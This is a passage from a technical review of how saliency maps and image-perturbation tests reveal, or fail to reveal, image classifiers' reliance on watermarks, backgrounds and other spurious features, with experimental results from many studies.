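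The correct share of saliency on the artifact is then close to 100%, whatever the artifact's size. Zhou and colleagues compute this share like an object share, using absolute scores, but they replace the object mask with every pixel that the artifact could have changed. Including all these pixels matters because a model can use the absence of an artifact as evidence. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, the model might classify an image as negative because the top is empty. A map that marks the empty top edge would then be correct.

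The tests used 100 ResNet-34 networks trained with five kinds of artifact: a blurred periphery, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of noise, and a watermark with the letters "IMG" and four digits. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. The saliency methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, a gradient-based version of SHAP, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the presence or absence of image segments.

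None of the methods consistently placed close to 100% of the saliency in the artifact's region. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. This gives an area-corrected share of about 1.7, well above chance, but 31% of the saliency lay on pixels that carried almost no information about the label. The methods often detected a watermark's presence more easily than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model predicts the negative class by default unless it detects the watermark, which leaves little for a map to highlight when the watermark is absent.

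The share should also rise during training, as the network becomes more accurate and so more dependent on the artifact. It rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. In the other combinations the trend was slight or noisy, which is a bad sign for using the share to rank models by how much they rely on a given feature.

Zhou and colleagues also varied *r*, which allows the bird to carry some information again. Shapley values then set limits on the correct share. Let *a* be the accuracy that the bird alone allows, and suppose that the artifact allows perfect accuracy. If the artifact comes first, it raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1. If it comes second, it raises accuracy from *a* to 1. Its average contribution, divided by the total gain of 0.5, is

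$$\frac{\tfrac12\,[(1-0.5)+(1-a)]}{0.5} = 1.5 - a \;\ge\; 1.5 - r$$

since *a* cannot exceed *r*. With *r* = 0.7, at least 80% of the credit belongs to the artifact. With *r* = 1, where all the labels are correct, the share could be as low as 50%. Most planted-artifact experiments, including those with the hospital tag, are of this last kind. A map that divides its saliency between the tag and the hand may therefore be accurate, even though it loses points against an ideal map of the tag alone.

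As *r* rose, the share of SHAP attribution on the watermark fell, as it should. Plain gradients followed the expected range only on images that had the watermark. There was no such trend for the other artifacts, even with SHAP, which is meant to approximate Shapley values.

### Comparing paired models

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) introduce BAM, a benchmark that tests only whether a region gets more saliency in a model that depends on it more, so it doesn't require an ideal map. They made 100,000 images by pasting objects of ten kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, at random places in ten kinds of scene. They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

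Removing the objects lowered the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. The object network therefore relied far more on the pasted objects than the scene network did. The model contrast score is the mean saliency on the object in the object network minus that in the scene network. TCAV had the largest contrast, closely followed by Grad-CAM.

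Two other scores measure false alarms in a single network. The first compares the scene network's saliency for an image region with and without a pasted object. The region should get less saliency with the object there, since the object is less useful than the scenery it hides. Grad-CAM and plain gradients did best on this score. For the second, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until it barely affected the network's outputs, though it still looked like a dog. With every method except Grad-CAM and plain gradients, the dog got much more saliency than the original region in over 80% of the images. Some of these methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so a visible dog can change the map even if it does not change the prediction.

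In a graded version of BAM, Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every image of one scene class, then of two, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forests always had the dog in training, and reliance was the drop in accuracy on them when the dog was missing. Grad-CAM's contrast scores correlated well with this drop, while Guided Backprop's hardly changed.

The models showed roughly two levels of reliance on the dog. The drop was between 14 and 21 points, with no steady decline, when the dog was in one to six scene classes, and between −1 and 2 points when it was in seven or more. A method could therefore get a high correlation just by distinguishing these two levels. Zhou and colleagues add that images without the dog were unlike the training images, so part of the drop may be due to unfamiliarity.

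### When only some images carry the mark

Artifacts rarely appear in every image of a class. Google PAIR trained versions of their cat-and-dog classifier with watermarks on none, half or all of the cat photographs. For each test image, they took the 0.5% of pixels with the highest squared gradients and counted how many fell in the smallest rectangle containing the watermark.

With all the cats marked, most of these pixels lay in the rectangle, though less clearly on images without a watermark. With half the cats marked, the network often mistook dogs with a watermark for cats, and their maps mostly highlighted the watermark. It also mistook many cats without a watermark for dogs, but very few of their maps highlighted the empty corner. Google PAIR mention as possible reasons that saliency maps may be bad at showing what is missing, or that the network may have made some of these errors for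 reasons unrelated to the watermark, since it had also learned features of the animals. An auditor who looked only at misclassified cats would probably have missed the network's reliance on the watermark.

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) raised the share of marked training images from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The mark was a solid block in a fixed position, with a different colour for each class. They measured reliance by the accuracy gap, which is a network's accuracy on unmarked images minus its accuracy on a test set with the same share of marked images as its training set. The gap starts near zero and becomes more negative as the network depends more on the block.

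Their experiment tested scores for named concepts, such as "smiling", rather than saliency maps, and it looked at the real concepts in the images instead of the block. As the model relies more on the block, the average size of these scores should fall along with the accuracy gap, which gives a positive correlation. Their own method, which hides each concept and records the change in the predicted probability, had correlations of 0.85 on celebrity portraits and 0.82 on everyday scenes. TCAV had correlations of 0.27 and −0.42, neither significant. For three versions of another method, PCBM, the correlations ranged from −0.84 to 0.71, and two versions had correlations with opposite signs on the two datasets.

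The paper describes the calculation inconsistently. One passage describes a correlation with the accuracy gap over eleven rates, and another describes a correlation with accuracy on unmarked images over four rates. The p-values it gives for TCAV are consistent with eleven. A method that hides parts of the image measures the model's response directly, so its success is less surprising than it looks. The same design would suit a saliency statistic well, because an auditor needs to know whether 20% more saliency on an artifact means more reliance, and experiments with only two extremes can't answer that.

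### Marks that attract saliency in any model

The strongest evidence against using saliency statistics to test for reliance comes from an experiment with a control that most others lack. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks on photographs of cats and dogs in three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

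The first group of networks learned to use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same correlation, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The second group's AUC was about 0.89 on both test sets. Clark and colleagues then computed the area-corrected share for the watermark's region, with and without the watermark, using integrated gradients, a gradient-based SHAP, two versions of LRP, and Deconvolution, which is related to Guided Backprop.

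In all three conditions, the share was much higher on watermarked images than on images without the watermark, which tended to have shares around 1. The presence of the watermark explained more than 45% of the variance in the share, and whether it had been tied to a class in training explained at most 3%. An edge detector gave similar maps. The share fell substantially when Clark and colleagues encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones.

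Some of this saliency may be correct. In the second condition, a network might need to detect the watermark to discount it and recognise the animal underneath. The watermark also slightly affected the outputs of networks that had never seen one, whose AUC was 0.87 on the balanced test set compared with 0.90 on clean images. But neither effect explains why the shares in both groups were so close to those in networks that had learned the shortcut.

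The experiment did not include Grad-CAM or plain gradients, the two methods with the fewest false alarms in BAM. The correlation was also weaker than in the textbook example, where the square marked every automobile and the two networks were easy to tell apart. The result is still a strong reason to distrust a high share on a conspicuous mark unless someone has also measured the share in a network whose training did not reward using the mark. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used for the horse photographs with a source tag, and think the tag may have stood out in those maps partly because it is conspicuous.

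### From inserted marks to natural artifacts

Yang and Kim describe their benchmark as an easy test and argue that a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones. But a method that finds a white square in a fixed corner may still miss a faint colour cast, and the results on blurred backgrounds suggest that it often will.

Networks learn diffuse artifacts at least as easily as small ones. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added either a small pattern or noise covering the whole image, ranging from faint to strong, to a few training examples of one class. They also use the term "spurious score", but define it as the fraction of test images for which adding the pattern raises the probability of that class by more than a threshold (0.1 with ten classes). The noise patterns generally had higher scores than the small ones. With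 the strongest noise, adding it to one to three training examples out of at least 50,000 was enough to raise the score significantly.

Such rare artifacts are almost impossible to discover from saliency maps. If 3 of 60,000 images have the pattern, a test set of 10,000 images with the same proportion will contain 0.5 such images on average. The auditor would have to notice the problem in maps of unmarked images, where the methods are weakest. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives an example with a planted patch. The classifier often mistook sheep without the patch for cows, and Grad-CAM could not reveal the patch in a misclassified sheep image because the image did not contain it. Tracing the prediction back to the most influential training images and computing maps for those images revealed the patch.

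Natural datasets also contain artifacts that nobody planted. When Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could find the colour cast of a hospital's tissue images, a few of the images had a black bar across them, and all of those in the sample belonged to one class. SpRAy grouped the images by whether they had the bar and missed the colour cast. In their blond-hair data, it often grouped portraits by background colour instead of gender. Both results would count as failures in a planted-artifact test, though the bar and the backgrounds may have been real shortcuts. But a conspicuous artifact that matters little can also obscure a diffuse one that matters more.

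Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their chosen method before any audit by training models that must use a known feature and checking that the method highlights it. The planted feature should resemble the suspected one in size, contrast, position and frequency. A successful test with a white square, for example, is weak evidence that the method would detect reliance on a scanner's colour cast. The test also needs a second model, trained with the same feature spread evenly over the classes, because that model's saliency maps show how high the statistic can go without a shortcut.

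## When saliency on the background is harmless and saliency on the object is misleading

A saliency map can correctly show what a classifier uses and still mislead an auditor, because some background information is legitimate and some artifacts lie on the object.

### Traffic signs on matching and random backgrounds

*Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) tested the first inference with six datasets of computer-generated traffic signs that differ only in background and camera angle. In three of them, each sign appears where German traffic rules would most likely place it, so a wildlife warning stands in the countryside and a warning about children stands in a town. The other three have random backgrounds. Each group of three has one dataset with only frontal views, one with medium variation in camera angle and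 one with high variation. Every dataset has the same 82 sign classes, with 41,000 training images and 49,200 test images.

They trained a ResNet50 and two sizes of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, on each dataset. For every network, they computed the share of positive saliency that fell on the object, using the same 16,400 frontal images with matching backgrounds. They did this with both Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, which divided each image into 49 blocks.

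| Network | Camera variation | Kernel SHAP, random | Kernel SHAP, matching | Grad-CAM, random | Grad-CAM, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | none | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| | medium | 0.654 | 0.633 | 0.627 | 0.588 |
| | high | 0.644 | 0.639 | 0.561 | 0.511 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | none | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| | medium | 0.636 | 0.625 | 0.816 | 0.701 |
| | high | 0.643 | 0.629 | 0.844 | 0.767 |
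| ResNet50 | none | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |
| | medium | 0.736 | 0.730 | 0.915 | 0.920 |
| | high | 0.737 | 0.741 | 0.920 | 0.916 |

"Random" and "matching" refer to the backgrounds used in training. Training on matching backgrounds instead of random ones lowered the object share in 15 of the 18 comparisons, as expected if the networks had learned to use the background. But the two saliency methods can show opposite changes for the same pair of networks. For ConvNeXt-Small with frontal views, the share falls from 0.659 with random backgrounds to 0.633 with matching ones under Kernel SHAP, but rises from 0.547 to 0.587 under Grad-CAM.

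The paper's 95% intervals are at most ±0.007, so nearly all of these differences look significant, but the intervals cover only variation between images. The shares appear to come from one training run per dataset, since Sielemann and colleagues describe two more runs only for measuring accuracy. As camera variation increases, the Grad-CAM share of ConvNeXt-Small rises from 0.547 to 0.627 and then falls to 0.561. Neither of the other networks shows this pattern, and training with a new random seed might well produce jumps of that size. The overall direction is more trustworthy than any single row. If the backgrounds made no difference, at least eight of the nine Kernel SHAP comparisons would show a drop only about 2% of the time.

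The lower shares came with little change in accuracy. On test images with matching backgrounds, the networks trained on matching backgrounds were more accurate in all nine comparisons after 100 epochs, but by an average of only 0.02 percentage points, or about nine images in 49,200. On random backgrounds they were less accurate in all nine, by an average of 0.04 points. For ConvNeXt-Tiny with frontal views, the Grad-CAM share fell by 0.13 and accuracy on random backgrounds fell by 0.05 points. An auditor who saw only the shares would probably have expected a much larger loss of accuracy.

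The shares were also a poor guide to which network used the background more. Training on matching backgrounds barely changed the ResNet50's shares, and Sielemann and colleagues suggest that this architecture cannot draw many useful clues from the background. Their accuracy figures don't support this. When test backgrounds change from matching to random, the ResNet50 trained on matching backgrounds loses, on average, about 0.06 points more accuracy than the one trained on random backgrounds. The difference is about the same for ConvNeXt-Small, whose Kernel SHAP shares changed several times as much. The ResNet50 also had the highest object shares of the three networks and, by a small margin, the lowest accuracy.

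Saliency may also have fallen on the background because the networks used the signs' outlines, and detecting an outline requires pixels on both sides of it. An outline can rule out most of the classes when the signs have several shapes, but it is useless when they all have the same shape. Sielemann and colleagues trained further networks on only the circular, only the triangular or only the rectangular signs. With Kernel SHAP, the object share was 0.03 to 0.08 higher than in networks trained on all the signs, a larger change than the drop caused by matching backgrounds. The outline explanation is plausible, but the single-shape networks also had only 25 classes to separate and fewer than a third of the training images. Networks trained on 25 classes of mixed shapes would have shown how much of the rise came from the smaller task.

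Triangular signs had the lowest shares and rectangular signs the highest. This order may simply reflect how much of the image each shape covers, since the paper does not correct for area. A triangle fills half of the rectangle around it, while a circle fills 79%.

Whether a classifier should use the scenery depends on what it is for. Most real signs stand where the rules put them, so a car's classifier that associates wildlife warnings with the countryside will be right slightly more often. The same association would be a fault in a system meant to catch misplaced signs, even though the saliency map would be identical.

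### Background that cancels noise

A background feature can help a classifier even when it has no association with the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain it with two features. The label *z* is 1 or −1, and *η* is noise that has nothing to do with it:

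$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = z$$

The first feature, *x*<sub>1</sub>, contains the signal and the noise, and the second, *x*<sub>2</sub>, contains only the noise. A classifier that uses only *x*<sub>2</sub> can do no better than chance, and one that uses only *x*<sub>1</sub> makes mistakes when the noise is large. The best classifier subtracts *x*<sub>2</sub> from *x*<sub>1</sub> and is always right.

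In a photograph, *x*<sub>1</sub> could be the brightness of the object, *x*<sub>2</sub> the brightness of a patch of wall behind it, and *η* the lighting. Suppose an object of the bright class (*z* = 1) stands in a dark room (*η* = −1.5). Then *x*<sub>1</sub> is −0.5, which on its own looks like the dark class, and *x*<sub>2</sub> is −1.5. The difference *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1, the correct answer. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns −0.5 to the object and +1.5 to the wall. The object's share of the saliency is 0% if the auditor counts only positive values and 25% if the auditor uses absolute values. Plain gradients, which are 1 and −1, give 50% in absolute value. An auditor could easily reject this classifier, although it makes no errors and has learned no spurious correlation.

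The background's weight can even exceed the object's. In a more general version of the example, the noise in the two features has standard deviations *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> and correlation *c*. Wilming and colleagues derive the best linear classifier, whose weights satisfy

$$\left|\frac{w_2}{w_1}\right| = |c|\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

When the correlation is 0.8 and the object has twice as much noise as the background, the background's weight is 1.6 times the object's. Integrated gradients, LIME, Shapley values and layer-wise relevance propagation all assign importance to the suppressor in this setting.

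Deleting the wall feature doesn't expose the mistake of treating it as a shortcut. In the dark room, replacing the wall's brightness with the average value of 0 leaves the classifier with −0.5, and it gets the image wrong. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) points out that maps highlighting suppressors therefore pass faithfulness tests. The paper counts such maps as errors because it requires saliency to imply an association with the label. The maps are right as measures of reliance, since changing the wall alone changes the output, but they don't show that the wall is a shortcut. How one darkens the wall also matters. Dimming the whole scene lowers *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> equally and leaves the output unchanged, while darkening only the wall in an image editor changes it.

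Haufe and colleagues favour a remedy called Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, the object scores 1 and the wall scores 0. Pattern was designed for linear models, though they also describe nonlinear extensions that did better on benchmarks. Pattern has a serious drawback for auditing reliance, because it can give a high score to an artifact the classifier does not use. If 95% of cat photographs have a watermark and the classifier ignores it, the watermark still covaries with the "cat" output, because that output is higher for cat photographs and most of them have the watermark.

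Suppressors arise easily in images because neighbouring regions share lighting, shadow and texture. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built 64-by-64-pixel test images in which a classifier must recognise simple four-block shapes on a noisy background. When they smoothed the noise, pixels under a shape shared some of their noise with pixels outside it, so a classifier could use the surroundings to remove noise from the shape. They compared sixteen saliency methods on three kinds of model and several backgrounds, including photographs. Many popular methods did not locate the shapes significantly better than random maps or edge detectors did.

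It is less clear how much of the background saliency in ordinary photographs comes from suppression. The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues gives some evidence against a large role. With all five methods, networks trained on watermarks that were equally common in both classes had less saliency on the watermark than networks that had never seen one. If suppression were the main cause, they should have had more, because only they could have learned to discount the watermark.

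An auditor can check whether a background feature might be a suppressor by training a classifier on the backgrounds alone. If that classifier does no better than chance, the background is not a shortcut by itself, but it could still matter in combination with the object. In one *XAI-TRIS* task, every image has two shapes, each either lighter or darker than its surroundings, and the class depends on whether the two match. A classifier needs both shapes because neither predicts the class alone.

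### Spurious features that lie on the object

A high object share is reassuring only if the artifact lies outside the object, which is not true of gender cues in celebrity portraits or a brightness change that covers the whole image. Clark and colleagues tested brightness as an artifact in a companion to their watermark experiment. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. Networks trained on these images had an AUC of 0.97 on test images with the same pattern, but only 0.64 when brightness was unrelated to the class. Networks trained with brightness unrelated to the class scored 0.89 on both test sets. The first group therefore relied heavily on brightness, but a location statistic would not have revealed this, because an animal's brightness is in the animal's own pixels.

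Clark and colleagues instead split each image into hue, lightness and saturation and measured how much of the saliency fell on the lightness channel. With four of the five saliency methods, this share was higher for brightened images and lower for darkened ones, whether or not the network had learned to use brightness. With Deconvolution, the share was higher for both brightened and darkened images than for normal ones, but only in the networks that had learned the shortcut. Separating the channels is a sensible way to look for an artifact that has no location in the image, but most of these methods were too sensitive to the raw pixel values for it to work.

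### Does moving saliency onto the object help?

In the hope of making classifiers more reliable, researchers add a term to the loss that penalises saliency outside a mask of the region the network should use. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) asked whether networks trained with masks generalise better, and whether those that do also have better saliency maps.

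The first experiment used synthetic images labeled by whether they contained one or two crosses. A box in one of the bottom corners gave away the label in the training images and indicated the wrong label in the test images. Ordinary networks used the box and had an AUC of 0. In this experiment, networks with more saliency on the crosses generally did have higher AUCs.

The relationship largely disappeared on chest X-rays. In one task, the networks had to recognise enlarged hearts, and 90% of the sick patients in training came from one of two hospitals. In the other, they had to recognise pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients were X-rayed from the same direction, either the front or the back. Both correlations were reversed in the test images. The mask for hearts excluded only the edges of the X-ray, and the masks for pneumonia were boxes around the affected areas. The table gives averages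 over ten training runs, and the IoU compares the mask with the most salient pixels of the plain gradient map.

| Training method | Hearts, AUC | Hearts, IoU | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked: shuffle the pixels outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff: keep internal features the same after shuffling | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
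| Adversarial: stop a second network from detecting the shuffling | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask: penalise gradients of the logit difference outside the mask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR: penalise gradients of the log probabilities outside the mask | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the IoU stayed about as low as before. GradMask produced the best maps, but its AUC was no better than chance. On hearts, shuffling the pixels gave the highest average AUC, though results varied a lot between runs, and it did not improve the maps. Viviano and colleagues doubt the validity of using saliency maps to diagnose poor generalisation.

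The GradMask result is better than it looks, because the test reversed the correlation. The ordinary networks' AUC of 0.20 means that they were relying on the direction of the X-ray. GradMask's AUC of 0.49 suggests that it removed much of that reliance without teaching the networks to recognise pneumonia. So the improved maps did accompany a change in behaviour. Viviano and colleagues also caution that their datasets were small and the shifts between training and test unusually large.

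They suggest two reasons why the saliency maps and the AUC diverged. A network can learn a pattern from inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it, which would put saliency outside the mask even without a shortcut. A mask also doesn't stop a network from using a spurious feature inside it. For example, the direction of an X-ray changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the lungs, so a network could learn the shortcut from the region it was supposed to use.

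Masks have worked better where the artifact is clearly separate from the object. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) used the object share itself as the extra term in the loss. They tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which all waterbirds in the training images are on water and all landbirds are on land. They drew boxes around the birds in only 1% of the training images. Accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, rose from 43.4% to 56.1%, and overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%. The improvement was much larger than the variation between the four runs, but the guided networks still misclassified 44% of the worst group.

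They then reversed the task, using the same photographs and boxes. The networks now had to name the background, so a high share of saliency on the object was a fault, and the loss rewarded saliency outside the box. Worst-group accuracy rose again, from 56.6% to 62.8%.

When training and test images had the same distribution, guidance usually made classification worse. On PASCAL VOC and COCO photographs, Rao and colleagues mostly found that raising the object share lowered the F1 score, which combines precision with the proportion of objects found. Some networks improved on both, by 7.2 points in object share and 1.4 in F1. The researchers explain that context that helps in training also helps on similar test images, and guidance discourages the network from using it. In pneumonia classification with no spurious correlation to remove, Viviano and colleagues saw a larger loss with ActDiff,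 which lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60, whereas GradMask lowered it only to 0.75.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, compared artifacts that are separate from the object with ones that are not. They placed pictures of clothing on small photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. They guided the networks in two ways. The first rewarded saliency on the clothing, either by penalising saliency elsewhere or by matching the saliency map to a mask of the clothing. The second used no saliency maps and added training images that showed the clothing without its background.

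On test images where the shortcut was random, rewarding saliency on the clothing raised the object share by up to 14 points on average but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Even 1.6 points overstates the gain, because the strength of the guidance was chosen for each method to give the highest accuracy on the same images. Training on the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in object share.

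To measure reliance directly, they compared each network's accuracy on images with only the clothing and images with only the shortcut. Training on the clothing alone was the most reliable way to shift the networks towards relying on the clothing, especially with the coloured square and with strongly correlated backgrounds. No method worked consistently with the colour cast, because the clothing keeps its tint when it is cut out. This fits the earlier results, where guidance helped with birds on the wrong background but was unreliable when the shortcut was spread across the whole X-ray.

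These experiments provide weaker evidence about networks trained without guidance on where to focus. A saliency map can be informative in ordinary training but stop being so when the loss rewards it. A high object share may then reflect only the extra term in the loss, as with networks trained to have low entropy. Checking with a different saliency method can help, because the improvement did not carry over equally to all methods. Dembinsky and colleagues used plain gradients in training, and the object share rose most clearly in maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. It rose less, and less consistently, with occlusion, LIME and SHAP.

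## Confirming reliance by changing the image

Scaling a saliency map to sum to one preserves how saliency is divided among regions but discards the size of their effect on the output. Suppose two cat-and-dog classifiers each put 30% of their saliency on a watermark. In the first, removing the watermark lowers the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit from 6 to 5 and the probability of "cat" from 0.998 to 0.993. In the second, it lowers the difference from 0.5 to −0.5 and the probability from 0.62 to 0.38, which changes the answer to "dog". An auditor has to run both classifiers on the image with and without the watermark to tell them apart.

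The auditor can report the result as a change in a logit, a flip rate or a change in accuracy. A change in a logit shows even small effects, which is why Jaheen used one for lesion-specific reliance. The flip rate, the fraction of images whose predicted class changes, is easier to explain but misses any effect too small to change the prediction. The spurious score in the planted-artifact experiments is a flip rate towards one particular class. A change in accuracy is cruder still, because images that become wrong cancel out images that become right.

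### Swapping the background

The standard background-swap test comes from *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020). Others had already pasted objects onto new backgrounds, as in Waterbirds, but Xiao and colleagues controlled for the effect of pasting by comparing accuracy on backgrounds from the object's own class with accuracy on backgrounds from a random class. They call the difference the BG-gap.

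Their dataset was ImageNet-9, which Adhikari and Mopuri later used to study object shares. It has 450 test images in each of nine classes. The table gives the accuracy of four ResNet-50 networks.

| Training images | Same-class background | Random-class background | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| All ImageNet images of the nine classes | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
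| About a quarter as many | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 |
| About a quarter as many, on random backgrounds | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 |

Training on random backgrounds removed the gap, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. It is unclear why the network trained on all of ImageNet relied less on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues tested finer classes and more training images as possible explanations, but neither had much effect.

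They also report that the network in the third row needed the background for 35% of the test images, meaning that it classified the original correctly but the version with a random background incorrectly. That figure is probably too high, because the network's accuracy fell by 32 points with random backgrounds but also by 12 points when the new background came from the right class. Pasting the object, or losing the particular background that suited it, may therefore account for about a third of the 32-point drop.

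The worst case looks much more alarming than the average. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network answer with the background's class. An object counted even if only one of the many backgrounds tried had this effect, so the figure measures how easily somebody could fool the network and is only weak evidence of how often backgrounds mislead it in ordinary use.

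Pairing an object with a conflicting background also shows which of the two the classifier relies on. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, on videos of a person performing one action in front of the scenery of another. Given one frame and 400 possible actions, CLIP named the background's action 15.1% of the time and the person's action 4.3% of the time. The second figure is probably low partly because many actions are hard to recognise from a single frame. The results also varied widely between backgrounds. When the background was a weather-forecast set, CLIP answered "presenting weather forecast" for 89% of the videos.

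### Adding noise to the object or the background

Adding noise changes part of an image without cutting and pasting. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) added random noise either to the object or to everything else and compared how much accuracy fell. They collected about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes and paid people to outline each object, along with attributes such as wings and wheels.

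A network that resists noise well will lose little accuracy in either condition, so the raw difference is hard to compare between networks. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divide it by the largest difference possible at the same average accuracy. If *a*<sub>fg</sub> is the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground) and *a*<sub>bg</sub> the accuracy with noise on the background, the relative foreground sensitivity is

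$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{a_{fg}+a_{bg}}{2}$$

The RFS runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean that the network depends more on the object. Suppose a network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, a difference of 20 points. With an average of 70%, the largest possible difference is 60 points (100% and 40%), so the RFS is 20/60 ≈ 0.33. A more robust network that scores 95% and 85% has a difference of 10 points, but its largest possible difference is 20, so its RFS is 0.5.

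Every network in the study classified over 90% of the clean test images correctly, but their RFS values differed widely. ResNets with adversarial training, which makes a network resist small malicious changes to an image, had the lowest values. Transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise grew stronger, while ResNets stayed about the same.

Moayeri and colleagues then computed Grad-CAM maps, kept the pixels with at least half the maximum saliency, and measured their IoU with the object. The average IoU was similar across the models, despite the large differences in RFS. Other location statistics showed some differences, and CLIP's transformers consistently scored lowest. But the adversarially trained ResNets had high alignment with the object, so an auditor relying on the maps would have judged favorably the networks that ranked last in the noise test.

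This doesn't prove that the maps were wrong, because noise leaves a region partly visible. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* that a network can withstand such noise and still rely heavily on the region. But a second test supports the noise results. When Moayeri and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the adversarially trained ResNets were again among the networks that lost the most accuracy.

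The maps were more useful for comparing classes and for finding features. Ships and birds had low RFS values in many networks. Moayeri and colleagues ranked the images by the average saliency of object pixels minus that of background pixels, and looked at the lowest-ranked ones. In these images, the maps highlighted water and coasts behind ships, and twigs and bird feeders around birds.

### Removing a feature

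Covering a feature removes it but also adds something new that the network can respond to. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 began to predict mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons, even when they blacked out the least salient patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the predictions that had changed were unrelated to what remained visible. They call this distortion missingness bias.

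It also affects saliency methods that hide parts of the image. When Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps for the ResNet with eight different fill colours, the maps agreed barely more than random maps would.

An auditor can check for the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class before and after masking. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the network assigns a fraction *p*<sub>c</sub> of the clean images and *q*<sub>c</sub> of the masked images to class *c*, this is

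$$D = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a network classifies half of a set of brain scans as healthy, and 80% of them as healthy after masking, then *D* = 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.19. Some of that shift would be correct if the masks hid tumours. But Sridhar and colleagues found that their transformer's predictions still shifted towards "healthy" when they left the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be, unmasked.

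One remedy, if the network is a transformer, is to leave patches out instead of painting over them. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer then mostly kept its original predictions, even with large parts of the image missing. Retraining a network on masked images also helps, but the auditor then measures a different network from the one in use. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and fit a linear correction to its logits, so that its predictions on masked images match those on clean ones. But the fit also uses images where the mask covers the tumour, so it may hide some of the reliance the auditor wants to measure.

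For convolutional networks, Balasubramanian and Feizi propose layer masking, which reapplies the mask at every layer. It also fills a narrow margin inside the mask with averages of the neighbouring values, so that the mask's edge does not look like the edge of an object. With layer masking, a ResNet-50 kept over 70% accuracy on ImageNet when half the image patches were missing.

An audit usually covers one artifact, which is less of a problem than covering scattered patches. With black patches, Balasubramanian and Feizi found that removing random ones lowered accuracy faster than removing the most salient ones first, apparently because the scattered squares look like a crossword. But a single cover can still mislead through its outline or colour. A black patch in the exact shape of a pair of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. For this class, covering the object in black or grey lowered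 accuracy much less than layer masking did, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the network recognises sunglasses from the rest of the picture. A cover can also make an auditor underestimate how much the network uses the surroundings. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out prairie grouse, the network often predicted "black grouse".

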